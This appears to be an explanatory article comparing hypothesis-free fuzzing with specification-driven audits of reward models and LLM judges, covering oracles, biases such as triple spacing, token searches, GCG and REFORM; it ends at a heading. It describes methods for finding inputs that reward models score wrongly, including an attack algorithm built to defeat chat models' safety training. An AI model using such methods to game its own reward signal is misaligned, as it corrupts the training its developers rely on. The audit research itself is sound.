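# Hypothesis-free fuzzing versus specification-driven audits of reward models and LLM judges

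## Reward models, LLM judges and the two kinds of audit

A learned objective is a trained model whose scores or choices stand in for human judgement when developers train, select or evaluate another model. Two kinds are widely used. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to predict how much people would like the response. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that follows instructions to grade a response or pick the better of two. Both cost far less than asking people about every response. Both also make mistakes, some of them systematic. For example, they may give an answer a high score because it is long, uses bold type or sounds confident.

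Researchers look for these faults in two ways. In hypothesis-free fuzzing, an automated search looks for wrong scores without anyone naming in advance the feature that causes them. In a specification-driven audit, people write down properties the scores should have and then test whether they hold. Both methods come from software testing, where engineers have used them for decades.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

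A developer who wants a reward model first collects comparisons. Each one consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and the choice that a person made between them. The developer then takes an existing language model and adds a small output layer, so that the network produces one number per response instead of more text. The training procedure, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step, usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the network gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

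$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice. It is about 0.20 if the person chose A and about 1.70 if the person chose B. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset.

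The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 0.82, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. An auditor therefore cannot identify a fault from a single score, only from a comparison in which the worse of two responses scores higher.

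People make these comparisons under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model can fit such data very well and reproduce the labellers' error. The data also record which response won, but usually not why. If winning responses tend to contain bold text, the network can lower its penalty by giving bold text higher scores, whether or not the labellers cared about it.

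### How an LLM judge works, and what the scores are for

An LLM judge needs no preference training of its own. Someone writes a prompt that contains the user's question, two responses and instructions for comparing them, and the model replies with a verdict. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. It lists qualities to weigh, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and requires a short explanation before a final choice of A, B or a tie. It also includes warnings against letting the order of the responses, their length or the names of the assistants affect the verdict. Its writers already suspected these faults, and they included no warning about, for example, the spacing between words.

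Some judges work from a rubric, a checklist for one prompt. In an example from Lambert, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition, and the rubric includes the rule that the response must contain exactly five.

Developers use both kinds of learned objective in three main settings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats over many batches, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the initial policy. An LLM judge given a rubric can supply the scores instead.

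In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first.

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an LLM judge to compare chat models' answers. A faulty judge can put the wrong model at the top of a ranking that developers and customers rely on.

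Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both favour high-scoring responses, so a fault that raises the scores of a few bad responses can do harm out of proportion to their number. Best-of-N will pick those responses whenever they appear among the N, and reinforcement learning may lead the policy to write more of them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, argue for inspecting a reward model's preferences directly, before training a policy on them, so that developers can fix faults earlier.

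### Random characters and written laws

Fuzzing began with a noisy telephone line. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount that one of them was working from home over a dial-up connection when rain put stray characters on the line. They were less surprised by the noise than by the fact that it crashed basic UNIX programs. The University of Wisconsin's fuzz-testing page dates the original project to autumn 1988, when Barton Miller assigned it to a graduate class.

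The team wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of UNIX. On each of the six versions they tested broadly, between 24% and 33% of the programs crashed or ran on without end. The team deliberately counted only these two outcomes as failures and did not check whether the other programs' output was correct.

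One of the bugs shows how random input can find failures that a careful list of tests would miss. The string "!o%8f" crashed a version of csh, a program that reads and runs typed commands. In csh, an exclamation mark means "repeat the last command that began with the following characters". No such command existed, so csh built an error message containing "%8f" and passed it to a general printing routine. The routine treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, but it had not been given one. The random generator produced this string by chance, whereas an engineer writing a test for the bug would have had to think of the command history and the printing of error messages together.

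Modern specification-driven testing owes most to QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Claessen and Hughes (2000) start from the observation that a testing tool needs a criterion for distinguishing a pass from a failure, and that the human tester has to supply it. The tester writes a property, a statement that should hold for every input in some range. QuickCheck tries it on 100 random inputs and reports any counterexample.

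Claessen and Hughes's introductory example uses a function that reverses lists. Joining two lists and reversing the result should give the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first. This law passes all 100 tests. They also try a mistaken version with the two reversed lists in the wrong order, and QuickCheck refutes it on the first attempt with the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. Joining and reversing these lists gives [1, -2, 2], but under the mistaken law it would be [2, 1, -2]. The function was correct and the law was wrong, which is a risk in any audit against written properties.

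Passing results can also mislead. In one test of a function that inserts an item into an ordered list, all 100 cases passed, but only 19 of them used a list with more than one element. A badly broken function could have passed the other 81.

Both tools feed random inputs to a program, but they differ in what the tester has to know about it. Miller's team only had to look for a kind of failure that any program can have, while a QuickCheck user has to specify what the particular program should do.

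An AI agent can also specify the properties to test. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, infer properties and test them. Testing one property, that samples from a certain probability distribution are never negative, exposed a bug in the widely used numerical library NumPy. The work still counts as specification-driven because the agent was told to test only what the code explicitly claimed to do.

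### The two audits applied to a reward model

A reward model returns a number for any text instead of crashing, so an auditor needs another way to decide that a score is wrong. Testers call whatever makes that decision an oracle. For learned objectives, it may be a rule, a label, a person or a second model.

With that addition, both definitions apply here. Hypothesis-free fuzzing of a learned objective is an automated search over prompts and responses for scores that the oracle rejects, in which nobody names the attribute responsible beforehand. An attribute is any feature of a response that one can name and check for, such as bold text. The purest case is an exhaustive search. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used each of ten reward models to score every token in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000 words and fragments,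 as an answer to one question.

Other searches use a language model to propose possible faults from the data. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, generates explanations of a reward model's choices on 50 response pairs, filters them, and ends with six candidate faults. These searches do use hypotheses, but the hypotheses come from observed scores rather than a list written by a person.

A specification-driven audit starts with a claim about how scores should behave. Many useful claims are metamorphic relations, which link the outputs on two or more related inputs. The tester can then spot an error without knowing the right score for any of the inputs.

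Wang and colleagues found a fault in Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking when they studied it. The model often gives a response a higher score when its words are separated by three spaces instead of one. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a senator accused of corruption should step aside, and the two responses differ only in spacing.

A tester working from a list of properties could include "extra spaces never raise the score". A few lines of code can then triple every space in a thousand stored responses, and the reward model scores both versions of each. Any rise in score violates the property. The tester doesn't have to judge the content of the responses, and can run the same check on the next version of the model with little extra work. But this check exists only if somebody thought of spacing. A list that covered length, bold type,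 bullet points, emojis and flattery would look thorough, yet the reward model could pass every item on it and still give higher scores for extra spaces.

A search with no list starts by sampling responses to many prompts and scoring them. A language model then proposes candidate attributes, which are features more common among the high scorers. The search builds counterfactual pairs for each candidate, meaning two responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in that attribute. It keeps the attributes that raise the reward model's score even though a second model, acting as judge, prefers the response without them. Then it tries variations on the attributes it kept. An attribute that passes shows a bias, which is a consistent preference for something that does not deserve it. Wang and colleagues' search found triple spacing through a typing error in one sampled response,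 which suggests that another run could easily have missed it.

The methods can feed each other. Once a search has turned up triple spacing, the property about extra spaces belongs on every tester's list.

### Seven classes of failure

One striking find does not settle how far to trust either method. For that one has to ask, class by class, which failures each method finds reliably and which it misses. Seven classes cover most of what auditors have reported or worried about:

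- Pervasive surface biases, where looks or wording shift the score on almost any prompt. On 512 varied prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold text, alone among the seven formatting features that Wang and colleagues measured.
- Biases confined to some topics. On 64 requests for how-to guides the same model also strongly favoured lists, a preference that was absent from the varied prompts.
- Rare triggers, meaning features that ordinary responses hardly ever contain but that move the score when they are there.
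- Inconsistency between related inputs. An LLM judge may change its verdict when someone swaps the order of the two responses. Christian and colleagues found that reward models drew finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones when the question was about the greatest thing ever, and that a negatively worded question reversed the pattern.
- Nonsense scored highly: strings of characters or words that no reader would accept as an answer.
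- Errors of fact or reasoning. Asked about events that never happened, Skywork-V2-8B scored responses with invented details 2.52 points higher on average, while the LLM judge preferred them in only about 16% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 amounts to a 93% preference for the invention.
- Unfair treatment of groups. Christian and colleagues report systematically low scores for mentions of Jews, Black people and homosexuals, possibly a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful text.

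The classes overlap, and triple spacing falls into at least two of them. It looks like a broad surface bias because a tester who inserts triple spaces will find the bias on most conversational topics. But triple spaces may be rare in ordinary output. Wang and colleagues found them in 0.0% of the responses they sampled.

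## What counts as a failure when nothing crashes

Any automated test needs a generator to produce inputs and an oracle to decide whether the output for each input is acceptable. Researchers have worked on generators for decades, but *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) points out that none of those advances helps with checking the outputs. The same holds for learned objectives. After a reward model or LLM judge scores a million generated responses, an auditor still has to find out which scores are wrong.

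### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information about correct behaviour comes from.

A specified oracle compares the output with a formal statement of what the program should do. One example is a stack, a store from which the last item added is the first removed. Adding an item and then removing it should leave the stack unchanged, unless it was already full.

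A derived oracle draws on some other source, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation or a second program written independently for the same job. Barr and colleagues also count metamorphic relations as derived oracles. For example, if a program computes $e^x$, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1.

An implicit oracle relies on knowledge that applies to nearly every program, for example that a crash is a fault. When no other oracle is available, a person has to judge the output and so acts as a human oracle.

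To say how good an oracle is, Barr and colleagues compare it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. Write $D(a)$ when the oracle accepts a behaviour $a$, and $G(a)$ when the ground truth accepts it. Then

$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

A sound oracle accepts only what is correct, so it never misses a fault. A complete oracle accepts everything that is correct, so it never raises a false alarm. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

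The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats every oracle as a rule of thumb that can pass a faulty program or fail a correct one. A program that takes ten hours to compute 2 + 2 = 4 passes a test that checks only the answer. If a printer misses a one-minute deadline because another computer had already sent it a long document, it fails the test even though it behaved correctly.

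### Why crashes are enough for a software fuzzer

Someone who feeds random characters to a text editor does not know what the editor should do with them, but does know that it should not crash. Barr and colleagues say fuzzing works because this implicit specification holds over nearly all inputs, whereas an explicit one usually covers only some. Checking for crashes also takes little work, because the operating system already detects them, as *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains, and the fuzzer only has to check for the signal. The simplest fuzzers observe nothing else, according to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018).

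Some memory errors do not cause a crash. An overlong input may overwrite one memory address with another valid one, and the program then runs to the end with a wrong result. Engineers catch many of these errors with sanitizers, which check for forbidden uses of memory while the program runs. As with crashes, this requires no description of what the program is for, because using memory that the program has already released is a mistake in any program.

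In Barr and colleagues' terms, a crash oracle is nearly complete but far from sound. It raises few false alarms, though they mention one exception, systems meant to find crashes. But it accepts any wrong answer that doesn't cause a crash, such as a calculator returning 5 for 2 + 2. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack web browsers, notes that sanitizers cannot detect logic errors either.

The faults that matter in a reward model all occur without a crash, since a wrong score looks just like a right one. Even a crude check for absurd values fails. A tester who cannot multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their head can still reject an answer of 7,000,000, but no reward score is too large to be right, because only the differences between scores mean anything. Testers usually have no answer sheet, either. Barr and colleagues quote an old description of "non-testable" programs as those "written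 in order to determine the answer in the first place". Reward models fit this description well, since developers build them to avoid asking a person about every response.

### Six substitutes for a crash

Auditors have used at least six other signals that a score is wrong.

Wang and colleagues' search uses a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as its oracle. They assume that it broadly shares human values, and they expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and aligned.

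That expectation looks optimistic given the results in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated apparently bad responses that three reward models scored highly, then asked several judges whether the responses really were bad. For one target, Llama-Nemotron 70B, human annotators confirmed 83% of the failures and DeepSeek R1 confirmed 71%, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. An auditor who relied on Llama 405B alone would have dismissed most of these failures. The choice of judge mattered much less for the other two targets, where the three confirmation rates were within about six points of each other.

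A judge may also rate behaviour as bad when many people would defend it. Ten of Wang and colleagues' candidate biases passed their statistical tests on unseen prompts. One is suggesting that a conspiracy believer see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Another is adding a short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the police or the platform when a user asks for help with something unethical. A reader could reasonably agree with the reward model's preference for both.

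An auditor can avoid judging each response by taking it from a source expected to produce a known class of response, either preferred or rejected. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, take a language model that writes the kind of response people preferred and steer it towards low scores. If the result scores below a response that people rejected, they count a failure. This assumes that the steered response is still good, but an easy way to earn a low score is to write something bad. They limit this risk by choosing only among likely next words, and they check samples with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, which means using a stronger judge again. The classes are also coarse. Both datasets concern safety, and a harmless response may still deserve a low score for being useless. *RewardExplainer* makes a similar assumption when building training data, where a rejected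 response still counts as rejected after GPT-4o adds a suspect feature to it.

When a question has one right answer, an auditor can use an answer key to identify failures. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models on four benchmarks of this kind, including school mathematics problems and the exam-style questions of MMLU. If a reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one, the auditor can count that as a failure without consulting a judge. This assumes that correctness outweighs everything else in the response, which is hard to dispute for arithmetic. The method doesn't cover tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a letter of condolence.

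Using human preference labels as the test oracle can hide the faults an auditor is looking for. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) correctly predicted between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets from surface form alone, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The voters may not have cared about form, since better answers may also look different. But a reward model could agree with many of the labels by scoring appearance, and an oracle built on those labels would accept the result. Attempts to remove such cues can introduce new ones. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred responses, and a rule that always picks the shorter response is now right on 59.7% of pairs.

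An auditor can test an invariance by making an edit that should not affect the score and treating any change in score as a failure. Whether an edit should matter depends on what the score is for. In an example from Chen and colleagues, changing a text's register should not affect a verdict on whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but should affect a verdict on tone. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which collects 191 relations from earlier research, gives a similar example in which changing a sentence's tense should not change the result in sentiment analysis but should change it in question answering.

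The tester also has to decide how large a change counts as a failure. For free-text outputs, the same study set its similarity thresholds by hand to catch 75% of the true failures in a preliminary sample, missing the rest in exchange for fewer false alarms.

A further weakness of invariance tests is that a scorer that gives every response the same mark passes all of them. Chen and colleagues tested real judges for this insensitivity to changes, using claims about scientific results. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. The test covers one narrow skill, so the second figure may be higher for other skills. Still, a judge that rarely reacts to an overstated claim would be a poor oracle for finding reward models that favour overstatement.

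If two programs implement the same specification and give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong (*Mutation Analysis*, 2022). Two reward models trained on different people's choices have no common specification, so both may be reasonable when they disagree. Small disagreements are also very common. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement tracks response quality in an artificial setting where a third reward model defined quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to provoke disagreement. A large disagreement is therefore good evidence of a bad response, but a small one gives the auditor very little information. Errors that all the models share produce no disagreement, a limit that both *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) stress.

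People make the final judgment in most audits, but they are expensive. Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators review 50 samples per method, while the LLM judges covered 128 prompts. Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when they check rules that a machine has proposed. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that a tool had inferred about how Java programs behave. Wang and colleagues' search similarly ends with a manual check for candidates that people would not find undesirable.

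### When most reports are false

An oracle that is right 95% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. If it checks 10,000 cases, 1% of which are real failures, and errs 5% of the time on both failures and acceptable scores, it will on average flag 95 real failures and 495 acceptable scores.

| | Reported as a failure | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable scores | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
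| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The oracle misses only five failures, but 495 of its 590 reports, or 84%, are false alarms. Acceptable scores are so much more common than failures that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real finds. Crash oracles largely avoid this problem because their false-alarm rate is close to zero, so a crash is worth investigating however rare crashes are.

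Real judges can be worse than this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes an example judge that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. At those rates, the same 10,000 cases would produce 70 real finds and 990 false alarms, so 93% of the reports would be false.

A generator that produces more real failures lowers the share of false alarms. If 10% of the cases were real failures, the original oracle would report 950 of them along with 450 false alarms, and the false share would fall to 32%. This is a good reason to steer a search towards likely failures instead of sampling at random. But a search for disagreement between the reward model and the oracle will also find the cases that the oracle gets wrong, so the oracle's error rate on the cases found may be well above 5%.

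Checking each report again helps too, provided the second check makes different mistakes. An independent oracle with the same 5% error rate would keep about 90 of the 95 real failures and only 25 of the 495 false alarms. Rerunning the same judge removes only its random errors, so if it penalizes a harmless phrase every time, the false alarm will remain.

The total number of failures is easier to estimate than the truth of any one report. If $t$ is the true share of failures, the oracle should report a share of $0.95t + 0.05(1 - t)$. Setting this equal to the observed 5.9% gives

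$$t = \frac{0.059 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

which recovers the true 1%. But the auditor has to know the error rates. Someone who believed that the false-alarm rate was 4% would get 2.1%, about twice the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators publish a judge's measured error rates, with confidence intervals, alongside its results.

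Searches for general biases average over many pairs of responses, which tends to cancel random errors but not errors that depend on the attribute being tested. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a case where a new version of a system raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good outputs but only 87% of the new version's, which makes the improvement look like a loss of 0.25 percentage points. The same thing could happen in a bias search if the judge were slightly worse at recognising good responses that contain technical terms, for example. The judge would then appear to be biased against a harmless attribute, and more data would only increase confidence in that mistake.

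### Is any search free of hypotheses?

Since everything depends on the oracle, one can object that hypothesis-free fuzzing of a learned objective is impossible. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Finding a failure requires an oracle.
2. Every usable oracle for a learned objective encodes a view of what makes a response good.
3. So anyone who runs a search has already supplied a specification, and the search only tests it.

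The need for an oracle is hard to dispute. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reaches much the same position from the statistics of examinations. It argues that answering any question about a judge itself requires either trusted labels or different phrasings of the judge's instructions. Without either, statistics on the judge's verdicts describe the sample of responses and the checklist, and the evaluator can't learn anything definite about the judge from them.

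The claim that every oracle encodes a view of good responses also holds for the six substitutes. An answer key puts correctness first, and an invariance test for spacing assumes that spacing doesn't matter. Disagreement between reward models doesn't show which model is wrong, so it is less neutral than it looks. Bukharin and colleagues resolve this by trusting a second model, looking for responses that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low.

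LLM judges are a partial exception. If a judge chooses response A when A comes first and response B when B comes first, the two verdicts cannot both be right, whatever makes a response good. Detecting this inconsistency requires almost as few assumptions as detecting a crash, although a flip between two nearly equal responses may not matter much. The exception doesn't apply to standard reward models, which give each response a single score independently of the other and so can't produce this kind of contradiction.

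The argument's conclusion is wrong because it treats a general standard as a list of suspected faults. Wang and colleagues' judge was given no rule about triple spaces, but it still preferred the normally spaced response and cited formatting and readability. "Good responses are readable" is a general standard, and a tester would still have had to think of triple spaces before deriving a test for them from it. Miller and colleagues' original fuzzer also had a specification, that programs should neither crash nor hang, and it still exposed faults that no one had thought to list. If having any standard made a search specification-driven, no fuzzing would be hypothesis-free and the term would be useless.

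There is also some reason to doubt that people recognise mistakes by consulting rules. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes experiments from psychologist Lee Brooks's laboratory in which people sorted items into categories and explained each choice with a rule. Their rules predicted their choices poorly, and similarity to items they had already sorted predicted them better. If expert reviewers work the same way, much of what they know about bad responses does not exist as a list that anyone could have tested beforehand. The evidence comes from people in a laboratory, so it is only suggestive about reviewers and provides little evidence about LLM judges.

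"Hypothesis-free" is a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues write that they "do not place prior restrictions on the biases" they look for, which is too strong. They wrote the 20 topics that a language model used to generate the prompts, and chose some of them because they expected interesting responses. They also steered the search away from attributes that would need major rewriting, relied on one judge's verdicts, and removed some candidates by hand at the end.

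Audits can differ in how much they fix in advance about the prompts, the responses or edits they try, the attributes they look for, and the verdict.

| Audit | Prompts | Responses or edits | Attributes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues' token search | One question at a time | Every token in the vocabulary | None named | Researchers read the ranking |
| Bukharin and colleagues | An existing set | Whatever a trained policy writes | None named | A second reward model, then people and LLM judges |
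| Pathmanathan and Huang | Two safety datasets | Likely wordings within one preference class | None named | The class the response came from |
| Wang and colleagues | Generated from 20 handwritten topics | Small rewrites of sampled responses | Proposed from scored responses | An LLM judge, then a manual check |
| A test for extra spaces | Any stored set | Triple every space | Spacing | The score must not rise |

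The attribute column separates hypothesis-free fuzzing from a specification-driven audit, and only the test for extra spaces has an attribute that someone specified beforehand. The other columns still limit what a search can find. Nobody had excluded length from the possible attributes, but Wang and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change a response's length significantly. Their search was therefore poorly suited to detecting a general preference for long answers, one of the best-known faults of reward models.

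## Searching for single responses that are scored wrongly

The most basic result of an audit is a single prompt and response whose score the oracle rejects. The simplest way to find one is to score every possible response, but this works only when responses are very short. A search over longer responses needs guidance about what to try next. Researchers have used the reward model's gradients, its scores on partial responses, and its scores on thousands of complete ones.

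### Scoring every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues took the idea for their token search from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who had argued for testing certain mathematical functions on all four billion possible inputs, since a computer can get through them. A reward model's vocabulary is much smaller. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens and models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000, including words in many languages, code fragments, emojis and whitespace. The ten open reward models they searched had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The first question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

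The rankings differed sharply, even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked responses were slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model, and mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse" for the Llama-based model. Neither love nor freedom is a wrong answer, so this disagreement isn't a failure in itself, but a developer cannot swap one well-ranked reward model for another and expect the same preferences.

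*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, traced the difference to the language models on which the reward models were built. It used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models favoured communion words. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. The follow-up was closer to a specification-driven audit than the original search, because it tested a specific suspicion with a prepared word list, whereas the original search had named no attribute beforehand.

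The researchers also asked for the "worst thing ever". If the scores measured only how well a word answers the question, a word that scored well on one version should score badly on the other, and code fragments should score badly on both. Most tokens fitted this pattern. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

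The models drew finer distinctions among positive words when the question was positive. Eight of the ten did so for "greatest" and nine for "best", but only five showed the reverse pattern for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that asking labellers which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart. That would be a handicap in safety training, where those distinctions matter most. They did not test this explanation by training models on differently worded questions.

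Common words also scored higher than rare ones, although a word's frequency shouldn't decide whether it is a good answer. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of it, so the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone. The effect then remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but the number for "worst" rose to eight. The evidence that reward models overvalue frequent words is therefore good for "worst" and thin for "best". The researchers suspect that the preference comes from the base model, which was trained to predict likely text.

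A low score for an identity group is not necessarily a mistake, since few people would name any group of people as the greatest thing ever. But it is much harder to defend the ranking from the Llama-based model above, which placed "homosexuals" second from last in its entire vocabulary, below nearly every code fragment.

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Users ranked "Black people" at about 200 out of more than 7,000 items, while the ten reward models ranked it at about 6,590 on average. The site's users are volunteers who may not represent anyone else, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

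This method stops at one token because the number of possible answers multiplies with each further token. With a vocabulary of 256,000, there are about 66 billion two-token answers and 17 quadrillion three-token answers. At 1,000 scores per second, the one-token search takes about four minutes, the two-token search two years and the three-token search more than 500,000 years. One-token answers are also unlike the answers reward models normally score, and the researchers say it is unclear how these preferences carry over to ordinary training.

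### Following the gradient to longer strings

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm first designed to find text that makes chat models ignore their safety training. It starts from any string, such as a row of x's. It uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how replacing each token would change the score, then proposes promising swaps. After many rounds, it arrives at a string with a very high or very low score. The number of tokens stays fixed.

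On the Gemma-based model from the same developer, the best single-token answer to the "greatest thing" question scored 4.56. Starting from three x's, GCG reached "\*\* LIFE." (the asterisks are the code for bold type), which scored 9.45. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this 4.9-point gap means the second answer would be preferred more than 99% of the time. The one-token search could not have found it because its high score depends on a combination of tokens.

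Longer searches produced ungrammatical text. One high-scoring answer about the best thing ever ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Answers that stressed the question's subjectivity also scored well, especially when the question was about the worst thing ever. Such answers show what raises the score, but to count one as a failure, an auditor would still need to show that it outscores a better answer to the same question.

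That step is easier for process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used gradients to raise the scores of reasoning already known to be invalid, so every successful attack was clearly a failure of the reward model. It also found that the high scores formed wide peaks, meaning that many similar inputs get equally high scores.

GCG needs the reward model's weights, so it can't be used on models available only through an online service. It also tends to find text that nobody would write. In tests on LLM judges, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to a language model. GCG's strings had perplexities of a million to 100 million, while strings sampled from the model itself had perplexities of at most about 100.

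### Steering a model one word at a time

Pathmanathan and Huang wanted failures that read like ordinary responses. Their method, REFORM, begins with a dataset of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$, and looks for new responses that meet two conditions:

1. The response clearly belongs to one class, preferred or rejected.
2. The reward model's score contradicts that class.

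If $y'_+$ is a new response of the preferred kind and $y'_-$ is one of the rejected kind, a failure is a case where

$$r(x, y'_+) < r(x, y_-) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r(x, y_+) < r(x, y'_-)$$

To find good responses with low scores, the researchers train a language model $\pi$ on the preference data so that it tends to write the preferred kind. It writes one token at a time. At each position, REFORM takes the five tokens that $\pi$ considers most likely, adds each in turn to the response so far, and has the reward model score the result. It then favours the token $v$ that gives the lowest value of

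$$r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text already written and α sets how much fluency counts. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens, but the accompanying code favours likely ones.)

Suppose one candidate token would bring the score to 1.2 and has a probability of 0.5, while another would bring it to 0.4 and has a probability of 0.1. With α at 1, their values are 1.89 and 2.70, so the more probable token is chosen. With α at 0.2, they are 1.34 and 0.86, so the token with the lower score is chosen.

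A reward model learns from complete responses, so its score for an unfinished response only roughly predicts the final score. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this because an accurate prediction would require generating many possible endings for every candidate. To find bad responses with high scores, they reverse the procedure by training the language model on the same data with the labels swapped, then steering it towards high scores.

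One prompt in the dataset asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank and manipulate market prices. Both of the dataset's responses, including the preferred one, describe ways to do it, and they score 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM produced a refusal with garbled spelling and capitals, beginning "No you shouldn't try to launch a CybeaR AttaCK", which scored −1.21. On a safety dataset, a clumsy refusal should surely score higher than a response that helps with a crime.

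Another case is less convincing. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. REFORM's response, a long, badly spelled refusal, scores below a suggestion of dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. The refusal is safer, but the dataset's preferred answer was to use glitter, and many users would consider a rambling refusal a bad response. The refusal arguably doesn't meet the first condition, which requires a response that clearly belongs to one class.

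Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with two baselines that do not use the reward model to guide their changes. One randomly perturbs existing responses. The other, attribute-based prompting, asks a language model to rewrite a response to make it better or worse on a named attribute. Both baselines did about as well as REFORM, or better, at finding bad responses that the reward model overrated. They did poorly at finding good responses that the reward model underrated, and REFORM found these much more successfully.

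A plausible reason is that a bad response is easy to improve on the surface. Rewriting dangerous instructions more clearly may raise their score while leaving them just as dangerous. Lowering the score of a good response without making it bad requires knowing something about what the particular model penalizes, which a general list of attributes may not include. REFORM gets that information from the scores. It is weak with bad responses partly because it considers only five tokens at a time. With ten or more, it found more failures but produced less readable text.

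This is direct but small-scale evidence that a search without named attributes can find failures that a list misses. Each method had one attempt per test example. The researchers trained the reward models themselves, and the models ranked only 63% and 69% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so failures were probably easier to find than they would be in a leading model.

### Repairing the reward model, and testing the repair

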